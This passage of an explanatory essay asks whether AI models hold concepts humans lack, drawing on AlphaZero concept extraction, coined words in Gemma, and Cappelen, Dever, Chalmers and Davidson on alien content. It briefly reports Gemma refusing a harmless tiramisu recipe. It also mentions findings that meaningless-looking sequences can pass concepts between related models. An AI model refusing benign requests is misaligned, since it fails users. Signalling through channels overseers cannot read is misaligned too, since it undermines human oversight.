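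If the two mechanisms always agree, an interpreter loses nothing by attributing a single belief, and an interpretivist won't care how many mechanisms produce it. But if they can disagree, the chatbot might write in a report that the bridge's limit is 20 tonnes, then say no when asked whether it is. Hofweber and colleagues measure credences using only yes-or-no questions, so their method might detect the mechanism that checks claims and miss the one that produces reports. The model that had learned a false law of gravity showed a roughly similar mismatch between tasks, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same. In such a case, the interpreter has to say which task her attribution is meant to predict.

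### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Showing that a model has concepts we lack is harder, because researchers mostly look for concepts they already have. Board games are a good place to try, since some programs play better than any human and anyone can check who won. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts new to humans in the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

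They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another, and assumed that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for the simplest direction v that distinguished the line it preferred from the lines it rejected:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

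Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a rejected line. Minimising the sum makes most of the entries in v zero. For concepts that involve preventing something, the inequality was reversed.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or familiar. The researchers first tested whether each could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and separately from patterns in the same number of positions from human games. They kept only the directions they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed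 27.1% of those remaining.

Four of the world's leading grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the continuations AlphaZero chose, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
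| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on few puzzles, with 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth player gained only one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no grandmasters practised on unrelated positions for comparison. The evidence from the networks is better controlled. Networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on positions illustrating a concept.

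In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it would provoke a pawn into advancing, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at once. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, so a queen sacrifice would work a few moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept and two of the four new ones. After the training, another grandmaster did worse on a concept that involved giving up material for space. The second grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one.

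After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters could explain many of them in ordinary chess terms, such as weak pawns and open lines, even when they found a plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it may leave its king exposed for longer to gain space. If so, the grandmasters learned new ways of combining and weighing concepts they already had. Even then, an interpreter who knew that AlphaZero represents king safety, but assumed that it gives king safety as much weight as a grandmaster does, would predict the wrong moves.

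### Coining words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and didn't need names for what they learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models will need new words to discuss such concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would have given it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Borrowed labels can mislead, as when researchers first trained linear probes on the Othello model to classify discs as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours".

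To coin a word, the researchers add a token to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. They used this method to create a word for the model Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its answers to each of many requests, and the researchers trained the new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When a prompt asked for an answer that was "extremely" this word, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When the prompt said "extremely not", the average was 3.2. The gap is small, but Gemma responded to one "extremely not" request, for a tiramisu recipe, by refusing, and from this the researchers learned something about what Gemma counts as bad.

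Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, in a small version of Gemma 3. They measured success as the share of a gap that the new word closed:

share closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

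The average was 92%, though the word for long answers managed only 36%.

They also asked the model what its new words meant. It said that the word for wrong answers called for responses showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had given it a definition. The model might have invented such descriptions, so the researchers tested them by putting them into prompts in place of the words. Longer descriptions, which a Gemini model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. Single synonyms did much worse. For a word that made the model say "like" more often, the model offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. The researchers had started that word's training from the numbers for "single", so the model may have been describing where the word came from rather than what it now did.

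Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, though they based this on their own sense of English and didn't ask other people what a lack answer would be. If they are right, an interpreter could understand every word in a prompt and still not know how a model would interpret it.

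Nearly all the concepts in these tests were human ones that researchers taught to a model. The closest to a machine concept was an answer that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. People can understand this definition, but they can't tell by reading which answers satisfy it. The model produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word.

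### Content that no human sentence expresses

English can at least define that concept, by mentioning Gemini. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) argues that an AI system could have alien content, which no human language can now express. Suppose people in some region are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a single factor. It finds this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that doctors haven't yet named. But it might instead cut across all our categories, so that we wouldn't even know what sort of thing to look for.

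In this case we at least know that the system is classifying things, and we might learn the category from examples, as the grandmasters did. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own maps. It adopts a strange geometry and mixes distances with times and political relations, until nobody can recognise its output as a map. They add that even when a system uses familiar words, as in "Lucie is high risk", it may not mean what a bank manager would mean by them.

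Their reason comes from metasemantics, the study of what gives words their meaning. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads from our use of the name back to him. Cappelen and Dever point out that this depends on how people happen to use names. If we had ignored the chain and cared only about descriptions, such as "the teacher of Alexander", the name would have worked differently. The words of a system outside our practices might therefore get their meanings in another way. For example, the meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend on how the archive that supplied much of its training text collected and stored web pages.

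There have to be limits on what can give something its meaning, or anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. They reply that a proposed source of meaning has to explain how the meanings it produces can do a job that meanings do. A chain of speakers passes this test because it lets people share and accumulate information about someone they have never met. It isn't clear that the archive passes. Filing web pages in a different order would hardly change what "snow is white" could be used to tell anyone, so Cappelen and Dever's suggestion needs more support than they give it.

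If an AI system did have alien content, we might still get close to it. We could look for a thought of our own that plays a similar part, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. Or we could adopt the system's word, say "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this. The first is to define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system detects when its red light flashes". We can then use the word at once, but we have learned nothing about the feature. "More probable according to Gemini" works this way. The second, which is what we want, is for "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. They doubt that just deferring to a machine, as we defer to a botanist about elms, can achieve this.

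Chalmers thinks belief and desire may be too crude for AI systems, so he proposes that interpreters record generalised propositional attitudes. These include states that work somewhat like beliefs or goals without being either, and their objects need not be structured like sentences. For example, a mouse's sense of where things are could be an attitude to a spatial layout, which can be accurate or inaccurate even if no sentence captures it. Some contents may be impossible to express in any existing language, so he accepts that a thought log may need new notation, which might capture them imperfectly.

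The direction v that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero is an example of what such notation could look like. It is exact, a computer can use it to find further examples, and it has no translation. But reading the numbers in v doesn't help anyone understand a chess position, so the grandmasters had to look at chessboards. New notation might likewise let an interpreter record that a model takes a bridge to have feature v, and predict where the model will send a lorry, but still leave her unable to say what it believes about the bridge, just as Stich could not say what a dog believes about a bone.

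Chalmers is willing to attribute generalised attitudes even to a thermostat, saying that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Talking this way avoids disputes about whether machines have minds, but it means that finding a generalised attitude in a model is no evidence that the model believes anything in the ordinary sense. An interpreter can give up many assumptions about human psychology but still has to assume, as Chalmers does, that any system with beliefs and desires will tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires.

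### Could a whole scheme of concepts be untranslatable?

Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of concepts that can't be translated into ours at all. He treated a conceptual scheme as a language, or a group of languages that translate into one another. So someone who believes in a completely alien scheme needs a reason to think that some sounds or marks are a language even though nobody can translate any of them.

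One possible reason is that the language organises the world in its own way. But organising requires a number of things to organise. You can tidy a wardrobe by rearranging the shirts and shoes, but the instruction to organise the wardrobe itself, and not what is in it, makes no sense. If we can say which things the alien language sorts, we share at least that much with its speakers. Another possible reason is that the language fits the evidence. Davidson thought that fitting all the evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true, however, through statements such as

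"Schnee ist weiß" is true ⇔ snow is white

where the right-hand side translates the left. With no translation, there is nothing to write on the right.

Partial failure is different because an interpreter can identify a local gap against the background of everything else she understands. Even then, she can't always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, as with the friend who called a ketch a yawl.

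Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, applies this to generative AI. He is replying to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who holds that a language model has no access to our world and builds a self-contained one of its own. Denson agrees that the models produce real language but denies that it is about a separate world. We can say that a chatbot has made something up only because we take most of its words to be about the same things as ours. For example, we can say that it has invented a bridge in Leeds because we take its word "Leeds" to refer to the same city as ours.

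Activations look nothing like language, but Denson replies that nobody translates between them and words. A model converts one into the other, so no translation has failed, and the same is true of the electrical activity in a person's brain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unreadable numbers must contain alien thoughts, but it doesn't rule out alien content. Researchers have found a representation of an Othello board in a model's activations, and if activations can represent a board, they might also represent something for which we have no word.

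Cappelen and Dever give two answers to Davidson. The first is that we might recognise an activity as intelligent classification and still find that none of our categories match. This is plausible, but the failure is only partial, because we have to know which things the system is classifying and usually why. The second is that Davidson's method needs a subject with beliefs and desires, and AI systems may have contents without either. They say that familiar systems have nothing like desires, although elsewhere they argue that chatbots do. If a system had neither beliefs nor desires, Davidson's argument wouldn't show that its contents were translatable, but there would also be no beliefs for an interpreter to find.

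The map-making system is the hardest case for Davidson. Suppose that nobody can read its maps, but lorries that follow them always arrive. Their arrival would be a good reason to think the maps represent something, and that reason doesn't depend on translating them. Davidson could answer that we have already begun to translate, since we know that the maps are about roads and show how to reach the quarry. If following the maps led to nothing we could recognise as a success, we would have no reason to call them maps.

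Thomas Nagel raised a different objection to Davidson's argument in 1986. Suppose everyone had the mental capacities of a nine-year-old. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that no one could have concepts he and his friends could never grasp. He would be wrong, because human adults have such concepts. Systems that outperform us make the objection more pressing, but it is strongest against the claim that every concept must be within our reach. Adults and nine-year-olds still agree about tables, rain and dinner, and a child can tell that adults are thinking about something even when she can't follow. This overlap is the bridgehead that Hollis thought every translator needs. AlphaZero shares one with grandmasters, since both know the board, the rules and the point of the game. So Davidson gives an interpreter good reason not to worry that a chatbot's beliefs are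 entirely alien, but no assurance that it means what she thinks it means by any particular word.

### Do models and people converge on the same concepts?

AlphaZero is an especially favourable case for finding new concepts, because it learned nothing from people. A language model learns from human writing, and it predicts that writing better if it draws the distinctions people draw. Kamath and colleagues found some evidence of such distinctions inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to give the opposite of the French word "petit" ("small"), they could trace its answer from features for the concept "small" to features for the concept "large". Fazi objects that a model can connect "sea" with the Italian "mare" but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson answers that a model trained on enough writing from that coast might make such associations about as well as most people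 who speak English or Italian.

Some researchers expect the remaining differences to shrink. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whether they learn from text or from images. To measure this, they took pictures with captions, found each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. The count is higher if, for example, both models place a bridge near viaducts. Better language models had more neighbours in common with image models. One explanation is that all these models are learning about the same world, and there are only so many good ways to represent it.

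The similarity was still limited. The highest score between language and image models was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or real difference. Their measure also compares how models arrange things, and models could arrange things similarly without sharing concepts. For example, two people could agree that viaducts are more like bridges than cats are, but disagree about what makes a bridge safe.

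Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, deny that making models larger will by itself close the gap between models and people. They accept that the gap seemed to narrow while models were catching up with human abilities, but they expect it to widen as models overtake us, because a system that can do what no person can may well rely on distinctions that no person makes. They also note that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, for reasons nobody can yet follow. AlphaZero only partly supports their prediction that the gap will widen, since the grandmasters could describe much of what they learned in familiar terms.

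Models could also become more like one another without becoming more like us. For example, "lack", a word that Gemma came up with, had the same effect on Gemini. In a stranger example that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues mention, Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that sequences with no apparent meaning for people could pass concepts between models in the same family. So an interpreter who asks a second model to explain what the first one meant may get an answer that both models treat as equivalent to the original but that she misunderstands. To find out whether its chatbot means what engineers mean by "unsafe", the haulage firm should give the chatbot and some engineers the same set of unusual bridges, such as an ugly but sound one and a handsome one with a cracked bearing, and see whether both sort the bridges the same way.
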